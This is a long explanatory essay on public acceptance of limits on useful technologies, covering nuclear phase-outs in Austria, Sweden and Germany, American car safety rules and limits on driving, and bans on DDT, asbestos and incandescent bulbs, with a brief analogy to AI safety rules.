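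Parliament banned nuclear power that December, but opinion then moved back in favour of opening Zwentendorf. The governing Social Democrats failed to arrange another referendum in March 1985. According to *After the referendum*, a history on the plant's website, the owners agreed to liquidate the company that month, by which time the plant had cost 14 billion schillings (about €1 billion). The Chernobyl disaster of April 1986 ended any remaining prospect of opening it.

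### Sweden: a phase-out that mostly did not happen

Sweden held its referendum on 23 March 1980, a year after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Six Swedish reactors already supplied about a quarter of the country's electricity, and six more were finished or under construction. Kireev's *Sweden. Nuclear Power Referendum 1980* summarises the three alternatives on the ballot, none of which would keep nuclear power permanently. Lines 1 and 2 would keep the reactors until the end of their working lives, with extra conditions under Line 2. Line 3 would stop construction and close all reactors by 1990.

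Line 1 received 18.9 percent of the vote, Line 2 39.1 percent and Line 3 38.7 percent, and the remaining ballots were blank (Statistics Sweden, 1980). So 58 percent chose a slow exit over a fast one. *Därför Linje 2* (1980), a campaign leaflet for Line 2, warned that a rapid phase-out would threaten jobs and waste money already invested in the plants. According to the leaflet, dependence on oil was Sweden's biggest energy problem, and 20 to 25 more years of nuclear power could reduce it. Unlike Austrians, Swedes were already using nuclear electricity and would have had to replace it.

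Jobs may also have led some people living near reactors to support them. The Christian Science Monitor's *Swedes -- sticking with the cheaper way to keep warm -- vote nuclear* reported that people living close to reactors were among the most enthusiastic supporters of nuclear power. County results don't clearly show this. Line 3 won slightly more than its national share in two counties with reactor sites, taking 41.4 percent in Uppsala and 39.5 percent in Kalmar. But the counties are large, and their totals could hide strong support for nuclear power in the towns where the workers lived.

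After the referendum, parliament set 2010 as the date for the last closure. By the late 1980s twelve reactors were supplying nearly half of Sweden's electricity, so replacing them had become much harder. The government forced only two to close, in 1999 and 2005, both at Barsebäck, across the water from Copenhagen. The Danish government had long wanted them closed. Upgrades to other reactors made up for some of the lost output. In 2010 parliament voted to let companies replace old reactors with new ones. Owners closed four more between 2015 and 2020, mainly because the reactors were losing money, while wind power grew. In 2025 parliament approved state support for new reactors.

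### Germany: an exit in three steps

In June 2000, Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the power companies to limit reactors to about 32 years of operation. A 2002 law put the agreement into effect and banned new plants. At the time, reactors generated about 30 percent of German electricity.

Angela Merkel's government later described nuclear power as a bridge to renewable energy, and in autumn 2010 it extended the reactors' lives by an average of 12 years. During that debate, about 40 executives and other public figures warned in newspaper advertisements that an early exit would destroy billions of euros of capital and make cutting emissions more expensive.

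On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan. Within days Merkel suspended the extension and took the oldest reactors offline. On 30 June the German parliament voted by 513 to 79 to keep eight reactors closed and shut the other nine by the end of 2022. The reactors were as useful as they had been the previous autumn, so a change in their benefits can't explain the reversal.

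After Russia cut gas supplies in 2022, the German government kept the last three reactors running through the winter, then closed them on 15 April 2023. Between 2000 and 2022, annual nuclear generation had fallen from about 170 to 35 terawatt-hours, while renewable generation had grown from under 40 to about 250, more than enough to cover the loss. But if the reactors had stayed open, wind and solar power could have replaced more coal, which would have saved lives by reducing air pollution.

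Replacing the electricity cost money. German customers paid for renewable energy through a surcharge that made up about a fifth of the household electricity price in 2021, before the government abolished it in 2022. In 2023 Germany imported more electricity than it exported for the first time in two decades, though wholesale prices fell as gas became cheaper. In a poll for the broadcaster ARD that April, 59 percent of Germans said the final closures were wrong and 34 percent said they were right, but the opposition was not strong enough to make the government change course.

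### Accidents, costs and dread

Accidents prompted Sweden's referendum, ended plans to open Zwentendorf and reversed German policy, but an accident was neither necessary nor sufficient for a country to reject nuclear power. Austrians voted before any of these three accidents, when Kreisky could assure them that 208 plants around the world had operated for decades without one. France kept its reactors after Fukushima, when they were supplying about three-quarters of its electricity. Germany's share had been 22 percent in 2010, which was easier to give up.

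Belgium is a partial exception. It passed a phase-out law in 2003, when reactors generated more than half of its electricity, but the first closures were more than a decade away. Its parliament repealed the phase-out in 2025, with several reactors still running.

Construction costs are a better explanation in the United States, where power companies cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Many of those cancellations came before Three Mile Island, as demand for electricity slowed and building costs rose. Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) argued that cost, not public fear, was the main obstacle to new American reactors. Reactors could still have been easy to replace, since customers lose nothing they would notice when a company builds a cheaper gas plant instead. But the company makes that choice by comparing costs, and may do so without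 any pressure from campaigners.

Emanuel (2021) argues in *Nuclear fear* that exaggerated fears made nuclear power too expensive to build in much of the world. Campaigners can delay a project through hearings and lawsuits, which adds to the interest the company pays on its loans. It is hard to establish how much of the final cost results from public opposition.

In *Limits to deployment of nuclear power for decarbonization*, Abdulla, Vaishnav and colleagues (2019) tried to separate dread of nuclear power from its calculated risk. They asked 1,226 Americans to choose a mix of power sources that would cut carbon dioxide emissions. Everyone saw information about the risks of each source. Dove and Clark, in *Public's Dread of Nuclear Power Limits its Use*, report that this included the number of deaths in each source's worst accident. Only half the participants also saw the names of the sources,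 so the rest did not know which one was nuclear power.

People who saw the names gave nuclear power a share of the electricity mix that was 6.6 percentage points smaller than the share chosen by people who didn't. Abdulla and colleagues estimate that dread led them to choose 40 percent less nuclear generation for 2050 than they otherwise would have. If both figures describe the same comparison, nuclear power's share was about 16.5 percent without the name and 10 percent with it. Reactors then supplied about a fifth of American electricity, so even people who didn't see the name would have chosen a slightly smaller share than the country already had.

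The two groups had the same goal and the same risk figures, so neither can explain the difference, and the name "nuclear power" put people off. Dread of accidents may not be the only reason, because the name could also remind people of radioactive waste, atomic bombs or reactors that ran billions of dollars over budget. *The Role of Affect and Worldviews as Orienting Dispositions* (Peters and Slovic, 1996), an earlier survey study, found that the images people associated with nuclear power and their broader worldviews each helped predict whether they supported it. This fits the affect heuristic, which Finucane and colleagues also tested using nuclear power.

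### Opinion turns back

If people gave up reactors because substitutes were available, support should recover when the substitutes become scarce or unattractive. Gas prices soared in Europe after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and governments trying to limit climate change did not want to burn more coal. AI data centres then added to demand for electricity. In September 2024 Microsoft agreed to buy electricity for 20 years from the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island, which its owner had closed in 2019 because it was losing money.

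Several long poll series show support for nuclear power rising or opposition falling. Rönnerstrand (2026), in *Ännu ett energival*, covers Sweden from 1987 to 2025. Gallup's *Nuclear Energy Support Near Record High in U.S.* covers the United States from 1994 to 2025, and Gallup (2026) reports answers to a separate question about how much the country should emphasize nuclear power. Századvég (2026), a Hungarian research institute, surveyed the EU. WePlanet Australia (2026), which campaigns for nuclear power, published polling by Essential Media.

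| Series | Answer | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden, Rönnerstrand | Phase out nuclear power | 73% (1987) | 32% (2025) |
| Sweden, Rönnerstrand | Use it in the long term | 17% (1987) | 52% (2025) |
| United States, Gallup | Favour its use | 57% (1994) | 61% (2025) |
| United States, Gallup | Put more emphasis on it | 39% (2021) | 46% (2026) |
| EU, Századvég | Oppose it | 45% (2016) | 15% (2026) |
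| Australia, WePlanet Australia | Oppose it | 53% (2011) | 27% (2026) |

Some of the starting points exaggerate the change. The Swedish series begins the year after Chernobyl, and the Australian figure of 53 percent was a peak after Fukushima. Opposition might decline as memories of an accident fade, even if energy stayed cheap.

The answers also depend on the options offered. In October 2025, a Swedish poll for Analysgruppen (2026), a network of energy industry experts and academics, found that 5 percent wanted politicians to close the reactors, 29 percent wanted to keep the existing ones but build no more, and 56 percent would build new ones if necessary. Someone who wants to run the current reactors until they wear out could easily choose the second option in this poll and "phase out" in Rönnerstrand's.

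The 2022 energy crisis can explain only part of the shift. Analysgruppen's *Opinion polls* and Századvég both note that support was already growing before the crisis. American support has risen and fallen since 1994. A majority opposed nuclear power in 2016, when gas was cheap, which suggests that people are less willing to accept reactors when they have a cheap substitute. But opinion was still divided in 2022, when 47 percent of Americans worried a great deal about the availability and affordability of energy. By 2025 that share had fallen to 35 percent while support for nuclear power had climbed to 61 percent, which suggests that worry about energy does not drive support from year to year.

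Comparing individuals gives more support to the idea. Bisconti Research (2026), a polling firm that works for the nuclear industry, found that Americans who considered energy a more serious problem were more favourable to nuclear power. It also reports that support has fluctuated while the belief that nuclear energy will be important for meeting the country's needs has stayed fairly steady. People can evidently recognise a benefit and still change their minds about whether they want the technology.

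Politics accounts for some of the change. Between 2023 and 2025 support rose by 12 points among Republicans and eight among independents, and these two groups produced most of the national increase. Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand (2026) describe a new link in Sweden between people's views on nuclear power and their attitudes to nationalist ideas. Holmberg and Rönnerstrand (2025) report that 67 percent of Swedish men and 38 percent of Swedish women favoured long-term use of nuclear power in 2024, although both sexes use the same electricity.

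Many Americans still prefer solar and wind power to nuclear. According to Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026), 66 percent wanted more emphasis on solar power in March 2026, 55 percent on wind and 46 percent on nuclear. Support for nuclear power was also weaker for a plant nearby. Fifty-three percent opposed building one in their area, compared with seven in ten who opposed a local AI data centre in another Gallup poll. More than a quarter of those who wanted more emphasis on nuclear power did not favour a plant near them.

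## Cars and the choice of safety rules over limits on driving

American campaigners who tried to slow cars down usually lost, while those who asked for safer cars won federal laws within a year of publishing their best-known book. Drivers would notice having to go slower on every trip, whereas a household could keep its electricity without a nuclear reactor. The safety rules made each mile less dangerous but did not limit how many miles people drove, and traffic still killed about 39,000 Americans in 2024.

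### Cincinnati votes on a mechanical speed limit

In 1920 Americans used city streets to walk, sell goods and play, and many saw the car as an intruder. *Street Rivals* (Norton, 2007) reports that judges and juries usually sided with the pedestrian. About three in four people who died in city traffic were pedestrians. Half of those pedestrians were children under 16, according to 99% Invisible's *The Modern Moloch*.

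Cities first tried low speed limits. According to Cincinnati Magazine's *Cincinnati Surrendered To The Automobile When Jaywalking Was Outlawed*, a 1917 law limited cars in Cincinnati to 8 miles an hour in the business district and 15 in residential areas. Motorists mostly ignored it. In June 1922 a committee of residents proposed requiring every car driven in the city to have a governor, a device that would shut off the engine at 25 miles an hour. That was higher than the 1917 limits, but the device would have enforced it automatically.

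Norton reports that 42,000 people, more than a tenth of the city's population, signed petitions for the proposal. Cincinnati Magazine's *How Automobiles Chased Cincinnati's Pedestrians Onto the Sidewalks* adds that the campaign's entire budget of $1,392.66 came from one manufacturer, Walter Pentlarge, who had hit a four-year-old boy with his car in 1915. The opposing committee raised $7,365.50 from 2,200 donors, including some large companies. The Chamber of Commerce, the Academy of Medicine and the Central Labor Council also opposed the proposal.

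Opponents' advertisements warned that the ordinance would build "a wall around the city", because visitors whose cars lacked speed governors could not drive in. Estate agents predicted that property values would plummet. Opponents also noted that a driver could defeat the device by coasting downhill in neutral. They said little about the pleasure of driving fast.

In November 1923 voters rejected the proposal by 92,427 to 14,012, or 87 to 13 percent. It received a third as many votes as it had signatures. Some people may have signed just to put the question on the ballot, and others may have changed their minds once they heard what they would have to give up. Support for the nuclear freeze also shrank when members of Congress had to give something up for it.

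Car owners alone probably could not have produced such a large majority. The Federal Highway Administration's table *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900* (2026) lists 15.1 million registered vehicles in 1923, about one for every seven or eight Americans. If Cincinnati was typical, many No voters did not own a car. They may have hoped to buy one, worried about the city's trade or thought the device wouldn't work.

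Speed governors kept some expert support after this defeat. Norton cites a survey published in 1926 in which 318 police chiefs favoured them and 161 did not. The chiefs suggested an average limit of about 35 miles an hour.

### How pedestrians got the blame

According to Norton, the Cincinnati campaign frightened car makers, dealers and motoring clubs even though they had won, because other cities might try something similar if the public kept blaming cars for deaths. The industry therefore promoted the idea that streets were for vehicles and that pedestrians were responsible for their own safety.

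The word "jaywalker" was useful for blaming pedestrians. A "jay" was a country bumpkin, so a jaywalker was someone who didn't know how to walk in a city. Drivers were using the word by 1909 to answer pedestrians who called them "joy riders". In the early 1920s, Boy Scouts handed out cards telling people that crossing away from the corner had become dangerous. At a New York safety parade in about 1924, a slow-moving Model T repeatedly hit a clown playing a jaywalker.

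The industry also tried to change how newspapers reported crashes. The National Automobile Chamber of Commerce, which represented every major manufacturer except Ford, gave newspapers blank forms for recording accidents. It used the completed forms to decide who was at fault, then sent its statistics back for publication. Before the first forms came back, one of its members, George Graham, was already saying that pedestrians caused most accidents. Norton found "jaywalker" or a related word in 124 articles from five large newspapers in 1924, compared with 119 in all the years before 1923.

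In January 1925 Los Angeles began requiring pedestrians downtown to use crosswalks and obey signals. The local automobile club had persuaded the city to delay enforcement until the club had publicised the rules. At first the police mostly blew whistles at offenders instead of fining them, and the laughter of passers-by embarrassed offenders into complying. Other cities copied the Los Angeles code.

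Norton disputes some historians' claim that Americans rebuilt their cities around the car simply because they loved driving, and he shows how hard the industry worked to change people's views. But Cincinnati voted before the newspaper forms or the Los Angeles code existed, so neither can explain the result. E. B. Lefferts, who led the Los Angeles publicity campaign, admitted that pedestrian control was "not particularly difficult to sell" to a "motor-minded" population. The industry's publicity probably worked as well as it did because so many people already drove or wanted to.

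### Nader asks for a safer car

By the 1960s most American households owned a car, and officials campaigned for safety mainly by telling drivers to be careful. In *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, the lawyer Ralph Nader blamed the manufacturers instead. In the first chapter he accused General Motors of selling the Chevrolet Corvair with a rear suspension that could make it roll over. Federal tests later found that the Corvair handled no worse than comparable cars, but his main argument did not depend on that model.

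Nader's argument centred on the "second collision". When a car hits a tree, the car stops but the people inside keep moving until they hit the steering column, the dashboard or the windscreen. This second impact is what injures them. Drivers will always make mistakes, but engineers can decide what a driver's chest hits and how much that surface gives way. Nader said that manufacturers had known this for years and had spent their money on styling instead.

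His solution let people drive as far and as fast as before, perhaps in a slightly more expensive car. In September 1966 President Lyndon Johnson signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which required the federal government to set safety standards for new vehicles, and the Highway Safety Act, which required states to run road safety programmes. No member of either house voted against the vehicle safety bill.

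The first standards applied mainly to cars built from January 1968. They required seat belts, steering columns that collapse on impact, padded interiors, stronger door latches and brakes with a backup circuit. A driver could go years without noticing any of these except the belts, which she didn't have to wear.

Congress had reasons to act besides the popularity of the remedy. General Motors had hired private detectives to look for damaging information about Nader, and its president apologised to a Senate subcommittee in March 1966. The scandal made Nader's book famous and weakened the industry's opposition to federal standards. The Center for Public Health Law's *The Seat-Belt Story* (2001) also lists insurance companies among the groups behind the law.

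### Deaths in total and per mile

Total deaths equal miles driven times deaths per mile. In FHWA's figures, the two factors move in opposite directions.

| Year | Deaths | Miles driven (billions) | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 85 | 21.02 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 926 | 5.50 |
| 1972 | 55,600 | 1,260 | 4.41 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 3,294 | 1.19 |

Between 1923 and 1972, the year with the most traffic deaths on record, the death rate per mile fell by 79 percent, but total deaths tripled because Americans drove almost 15 times as far. From 1966 to 2024, the rate fell by 78 percent and total deaths by only 23 percent. Someone deciding whether to make a trip should care about the rate, which has improved greatly, but progress in reducing the number of people killed has been modest.

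A third measure, deaths per resident, adjusts for population growth but not for the growth in driving. It fell by 44 percent between 1975 and 2024, while deaths per mile fell by 64 percent, according to *Fatality Facts 2024* (2026) from IIHS, an institute funded by insurers.

The latest figures are better. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) estimates 36,640 deaths in 2025, or 1.10 per 100 million miles. The agency estimates 7,770 deaths in the first quarter of 2026, 4.3 percent fewer than a year earlier.

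The 1966 laws don't account for the whole fall in the death rate. The rate fell by about 3.1 percent a year from 1923 to 1966 and by about 2.6 percent a year from 1966 to 2024, so it fell at least as fast before the federal standards as after them. Better roads, more experienced drivers and better emergency medicine also helped. The early figures are rough, and the National Safety Council's *Car Crash Deaths and Rates* gives the 1923 rate as 18.65 instead of 21.02.

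Comparing crashes in cars with and without a safety feature gives better evidence. Using such comparisons, NHTSA has estimated that vehicle safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012, more than half of them through seat belts.

### The car that would not start

In the early 1970s, most Americans did not wear seat belts. According to the Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004), the government then required every new car from 15 August 1973 to have an interlock, which prevented the engine from starting until the people in the front seats had pulled out or fastened their belts.

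The interlock raised belt use at first. Observers at 138 sites found 59 percent of drivers wearing belts in 1974 models, which had interlocks, and 28 percent in 1973 models, which had only a light and a buzzer. A government study in 19 cities found rates of 67 and 28 percent. Belt use then fell as drivers disconnected the device or found ways around it. In the government's only trial before the rule, which used rental cars, a third of drivers had said they would disconnect such a system in their own car.

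Congress ended the interlock requirement in the *Motor Vehicle and Schoolbus Safety Amendments of 1974*, which became law on 27 October 1974, just over 14 months after the rule took effect. The law also banned any requirement for a buzzer lasting more than eight seconds. President Gerald Ford, in his *Statement on Signing the Motor Vehicle and School bus Safety Amendments* (1974), called the interlock "intensely unpopular with the American motorist" and an unacceptable intrusion into people's lives.

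The same law confirmed a fuel-system standard meant to stop petrol leaks in crashes. It also required new safety standards for school buses and free repairs for dangerous defects. Drivers had no reason to object to these measures because none changed what a driver had to do. The White House's file on the bill, *Enrolled Bill S. 355* (1974), shows that Congress prohibited garages from disabling required safety equipment but made an exception for interlocks and belt buzzers. The National Transportation Safety Board disliked the section on belts but accepted the bill for its other safety measures.

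Drivers opposed the interlock, although it did not limit their driving and fastening a belt takes only a few seconds. Users may therefore reject a safety rule even when it leaves the product on sale. The interlock irritated drivers at the start of every trip, but they saw its benefit only in a crash. Many did not believe in that benefit, and some thought belts were dangerous. Marist Poll attributes the opposition partly to the low rate of belt use at the time.

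Car makers may have contributed to the repeal. Mother Jones' *Ultimate Fix* (1977) reports that some congressional staff claimed the Ford Motor Company wrote the anti-interlock amendment that Representative Louis Wyman introduced. The claim is unproven, and the drivers who were disconnecting their interlocks disliked the device regardless of any lobbying.

The public's resistance to compulsory belts did not last. In a 1978 survey, Americans preferred automatic protection, such as air bags, by two to one over any policy that forced people to buckle up. By 1992, 93 percent of the population lived in states with belt laws. The car industry had lobbied hard for these laws, partly because a federal rule would end the requirement for automatic protection if enough states passed them. By the early 2000s, three-quarters of Americans wore belts. Like the interlock, the laws required people to buckle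 up, but a driver could break them and still start the car.

### Two limits on driving that took effect

In January 1974, during an oil shortage, Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour, mainly to save fuel. Road deaths fell from 55,096 in 1973 to 46,049 in 1974, according to FHWA, a drop of 16 percent, although people drove only 2.5 percent fewer miles. Lower speeds probably explain much of this, but the shortage also changed when and why people drove. Many drivers disobeyed the limit. Congress relaxed it in 1987 and repealed it in 1995, when petrol was cheap again.

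New York's congestion charge is a more recent limit on driving. In June 2024 Governor Kathy Hochul postponed a planned $15 charge a few weeks before it was due to start, saying that households could not afford it. She revived it at $9 after the November elections. Since 5 January 2025, most car drivers have paid that amount to enter Manhattan south of 60th Street during the day, and the money goes to public transport. About a tenth fewer vehicles entered the zone in the first year.

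A Siena College poll in December 2024 found about half of the state's voters against the charge and roughly three in ten in favour. In March 2025 Siena asked whether the charge should stay, and more city voters wanted to keep it than end it, though opponents still outnumbered supporters statewide. The two questions were different, and President Donald Trump had tried to end the charge in February, which may have made city Democrats more willing to defend it. The polls therefore can't show how many people changed their minds because the streets were quieter.

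Stockholm provides clearer evidence, because the city tried its congestion charge for seven months in 2006 before voting on it. Support rose from about a third of residents before the trial to a narrow majority in the referendum that September, and to around two-thirds in later years. People had apparently overestimated how much they would lose.

These charges also burdened the public less than Cincinnati's proposed speed governors would have. Most people who work in the New York zone arrive by public transport, and more than half of the city's households have no car. Drivers who don't want to pay can take the subway, a substitute few American cities could offer.

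### What safer cars left undone

Campaigners had more success when they tried to make driving safer than when they tried to reduce or slow it, because people valued driving. The cases don't prove this cause, since the Cincinnati proposal had practical flaws and applied to only one city, and a corporate scandal helped Nader. But the repeal of the interlock rule is hard to explain in any other way. It was the one rule that drivers noticed, and Congress abolished it in the same law that kept the others.

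One could object that the campaigners who accepted this bargain won too little. FHWA's yearly figures add up to about 2.5 million deaths on American roads from 1967 to 2024. Standards for new cars could not stop people from driving more, and may even have encouraged it by making driving safer. Safety rules for AI could have the same limitation if they made each system less dangerous while companies built and used far more systems.

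The objection is strongest if stricter limits were politically possible. Britain and Sweden have fewer than 3 road deaths a year per 100,000 people, compared with about 11 in the United States, and most of their households own cars too. Both countries have relied more on speed cameras and low urban speed limits, although their residents also drive less. This suggests that a public attached to its cars will accept more restraint than Americans have accepted. But the 1923 vote gives little reason to think that American campaigners could have won such limits by holding out for them.

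Since July 2024 the European Union has required new cars to have a system that detects the speed limit and warns or slows a driver who exceeds it, though the driver can switch it off. No large market has adopted anything closer to the speed governor proposed in Cincinnati.

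## Bans on useful products that had substitutes

Bans on DDT, asbestos and incandescent bulbs took away useful products that had substitutes. Farmers could spray other insecticides, for example, and households could buy other kinds of bulbs. These bans met the most resistance where the substitutes were poor or expensive. By contrast, drinkers in the United States never accepted a substitute for alcohol, and Prohibition lasted less than 14 years.

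### What a user loses

A simple formula gives the loss to one user from a ban:

loss = value of the product − value of the best substitute + cost of switching

"Value" means what a product is worth to a consumer, minus what she pays to buy and run it. The cost of switching is any one-off expense or trouble, such as replacing equipment that doesn't work with the substitute. If there is no substitute, she loses the banned product's whole value. If the substitute is better, the ban can leave her better off.

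Suppose a living-room lamp is on for 1,000 hours a year, and its owner likes incandescent and LED light equally. According to the Appliance Standards Awareness Project's *New Light Bulb Standards Will Lower Costs, Cut Climate Pollution*, many LED bulbs use 8 to 10 watts. The other figures in the table are round numbers, with electricity at 17 cents per kilowatt-hour.

| Over ten years (10,000 hours) | Incandescent | LED |
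|---|---|---|
| Price of one bulb | $1 | $2 |
| Power | 60 watts | 9 watts |
| Lifetime of one bulb | 1,000 hours | At least 10,000 hours |
| Cost of bulbs | $10 | $2 |
| Cost of electricity | $102 | $15.30 |
| Total | $112 | $17.30 |

The buyer values light from an LED and an incandescent bulb equally, so a ban on incandescent bulbs changes only her costs, saving her about $95. If the LED flickers on her old dimmer switch and a new switch costs $20, she still saves about $75.

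In a cupboard where the light is on for ten hours a year, an LED costs 13 cents more over ten years than an incandescent bulb ($2.15 versus $2.02, including electricity). A critic of the American rules quoted in California Insider's *Trump Sought to Reverse Ban on Incandescent Light Bulbs* makes this point about rarely used fixtures and adds that some people prefer incandescent light.

The date of the ban matters even more. In about 2010, an LED that could replace a 60-watt bulb cost around $40 and used about 12 watts. The owner of the cupboard light would have lost about $38 by switching to one. The owner of the living-room lamp would still have saved money over ten years, but would have needed more than four years to recover the price of the bulb.

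Supporters say a ban is needed even though LEDs save people money, because shoppers notice the price on the shelf more than the cost of electricity, and because landlords often choose bulbs while tenants pay the bills. Opponents say people know what they like. In the living-room example, though, the ban would hurt the owner only if she valued incandescent light from that one lamp at over $9 a year more than LED light. The formula leaves out any resentment she feels towards a government that tells her which bulb to buy.

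### DDT

American farmers and households used the insecticide DDT widely after 1945. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) survey *DDT Regulatory History* attributes its early popularity to its "reasonable cost, effectiveness, persistence, and versatility". DDT also saved lives. Allied armies used it in the Second World War against the lice that spread typhus. A federal programme later sprayed it inside millions of southern homes to eliminate malaria from the United States, where better drainage and housing had already made the disease rare.

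DDT's persistence was also its main drawback. It accumulates in animals' fat and becomes more concentrated further up the food chain, and it thinned the eggshells of birds such as eagles and pelicans. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* made many Americans aware of these dangers in 1962.

Farmers were already using less DDT by the time of the ban. Annual use fell from a peak of about 80 million pounds in 1959 to just under 12 million in the early 1970s. According to the EPA's survey, the causes included insect resistance, better pesticides and public concern. Resistance spreads because the few insects that survive spraying pass the trait on. Farmers then get less from each pound of DDT, so they lose less from a ban even if the substitutes don't improve. According to EPA's *DDT*, the Department of Agriculture began prohibiting many uses in the late 1950s and 1960s, partly because the benefits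 were declining.

On 14 June 1972 William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, cancelled nearly all remaining uses of DDT from the end of that year. He overruled a hearing examiner who had concluded, after months of testimony, that the essential uses should continue. More than 80 percent of the DDT that Americans still used was applied to cotton, so the ban directly affected few households. The main substitute on cotton, methyl parathion, breaks down faster but is far more poisonous to anyone who handles it. Ruckelshaus delayed the ban partly so that farmers could learn to use such chemicals safely. The switch therefore put farm workers' health at risk.

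EPA's *DDT Ban Takes Effect* (1972) lists the order's exceptions as public health, quarantine, a few minor crops and exports. The EPA cancelled these last farm uses in April 1973 and refused a new one for stored sweet potatoes, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Cancellation of Last Agricultural Registrations for DDT Use* (1973). The Environmental Law Reporter thought the agency had informally weighed costs against benefits in deciding whether to allow emergency spraying of forests, and warned that such judgments could lead to more DDT use. But in 1974 the EPA did let the Forest Service spray DDT on north-western forests against the tussock moth, whose caterpillars were killing Douglas firs, because the service had no proven substitute.

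Substitutes were also weaker in malaria control. DDT sprayed on the inside walls of a house can kill or repel mosquitoes for six months or more, while many alternatives wear off sooner or cost more. In 1996 South Africa replaced DDT with pyrethroids, another class of insecticide. A mosquito species resistant to pyrethroids then returned, and reported malaria cases rose from under 10,000 in 1995 to more than 60,000 in 2000. The government brought DDT back that year and cases fell steeply, although a better malaria drug introduced soon afterwards also helped.

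The Stockholm Convention, a 2001 treaty on long-lasting pollutants, prohibits DDT in farming but lets countries spray it against insects that carry disease. According to the EPA, each country decides whether to do so.

The 1972 American ban on DDT could not itself have stopped spraying abroad, because it exempted public health uses and exports. Some critics still blame it for millions of malaria deaths in poor countries, but resistant mosquitoes, which farmers' spraying had helped to breed, had weakened DDT programmes before the ban. The critics have a better case against the aid agencies that later became reluctant to pay for DDT, because a substitute that seems adequate can fail, as one did in South Africa.

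### Asbestos

Asbestos is a group of fibrous minerals that don't burn. Manufacturers put it in insulation, roofing, floor tiles, cement pipes and car brakes. People who inhale the fibres can develop lung cancer or mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, often decades later. Householders benefited from fire protection and durable roofs, but most didn't know which products contained asbestos and would not have noticed a substitute that worked as well.

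In July 1989 the EPA issued a rule to ban nearly all asbestos products in three stages over about seven years. Manufacturers sued, and in October 1991 the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court struck down most of the rule. The law required the EPA to choose the least burdensome way of removing an unreasonable risk. The judges found that the EPA had compared a ban with doing nothing and had not properly considered measures in between, such as warning labels or limits on exposure at work.

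In *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991), the Fifth Circuit judges also objected to the cost. They calculated that banning asbestos pipe would cost $43 million to $76 million for each life saved. They remarked that swallowed toothpicks would probably kill more than twice as many people over 13 years as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The EPA had discussed substitutes in its explanation of the rule, but the judges thought it had paid too little attention to their dangers. Some pipe makers would switch to plastic made from vinyl chloride, which causes cancer. Non-asbestos brakes might not work as well in a car designed for asbestos ones, which would leave drivers worse off even if they never knew the cause.

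Part of the ban survived, mainly where American manufacturers had no sales to lose. The Fifth Circuit (1992) clarified that the EPA could still ban asbestos products that American companies had already stopped making, and could stop companies from introducing new uses.

According to Rothschild (2024), the EPA never again used the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 to try to prohibit a chemical already on the market. Officials, environmental groups and members of Congress argued for decades about why the rule had failed. Some blamed the requirement to weigh costs against benefits. In 2016 Congress rewrote the law and removed the requirement that the EPA choose the least burdensome option.

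American asbestos consumption collapsed without a general ban, from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to some 55,000 in 1989 and 15,000 in 2000. Lawsuits by sick workers had made asbestos ruinously expensive for companies. They could use substitutes for most purposes, and consumers barely noticed the change.

The EPA tried again in March 2024, banning chrysotile, the last type of asbestos still in commercial use in the United States. Asbestos was hardest to replace in the production of chlorine, which water companies use as a disinfectant. Eight plants used asbestos diaphragms to separate chemicals during production. Other plants already made chlorine without asbestos, so a substitute existed, but converting a plant is slow and expensive. In the formula, nearly all the loss was the cost of switching. The rule therefore gave these plants at least five years, according to The Independent's *EPA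 will revisit Biden-era ban on the last type of asbestos* (2025). Rodgers (2026), in *Advocates Hail Industry's Drop of Key Asbestos Ban Challenge*, reports that campaigners complain of phase-outs lasting up to 12 years.

In June 2025 the Trump administration told the Fifth Circuit that it would reconsider the asbestos ban, which it expected to take about 30 months. In July, after an outcry from asbestos opponents, it dropped the plan and said it would defend the rule (Star Tribune, *Trump administration pulls back on plans to rewrite Biden-era asbestos ban*, 2025). According to Rodgers, the chemical industry stopped arguing in May 2026 that the EPA had overestimated the risk of asbestos, but still contested the ban as it applied to chemical plants.

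On 19 November 2026 the court dismissed the case. The National Law Review's *Fifth Circuit Dismisses Challenges to EPA's Asbestos Rule for Lack of Standing* (2026) reports that neither the industry groups nor the unions and health campaigners, who wanted a stricter rule, had shown they had the right to sue. The rule remains in force, but the judges did not decide whether it is lawful. Another panel of the same court had recently struck down the EPA's rule on methylene chloride, a solvent, so other chemical bans may be more vulnerable.

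European governments acted much earlier. Germany banned asbestos in 1993, France in 1997 and Britain in 1999, and the EU required all its members to do so by 2005, with an exception for existing chlorine plants that used asbestos diaphragms. Canada, then a large exporter, challenged the French ban at the World Trade Organization and lost in 2001. American builders had access to much the same substitutes as European ones, so the 1991 judgment is a more likely reason for the long American delay than consumers' attachment to asbestos.

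### Incandescent bulbs

Unlike asbestos, light bulbs are products people choose, handle and look at every day. The EU began phasing out incandescent bulbs in September 2009, starting with the brightest and the frosted ones, and reached 25-watt bulbs in 2012.

The substitutes in 2009 had obvious faults. Compact fluorescent bulbs saved electricity but contained a little mercury, and many were slow to brighten and did not work with dimmers. Halogen bulbs gave light similar to that of incandescent bulbs but saved much less electricity than compact fluorescents. LEDs were expensive. Some Germans bought enough incandescent bulbs to last for years. In 2010 two German entrepreneurs sold them as small heaters called "heatballs" until the authorities stopped the sales.

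The American law, which President George W. Bush signed in 2007, was milder at first. It required household bulbs to be roughly 25 percent more efficient but did not ban incandescents outright, according to inside.lighting's *DOE Seeks New Path for Future Light Bulb Standards* (2026). The limits took effect in stages from 2012. Incandescent bulbs with halogen gas could meet them, so people who disliked fluorescent light could still buy a familiar kind of bulb.

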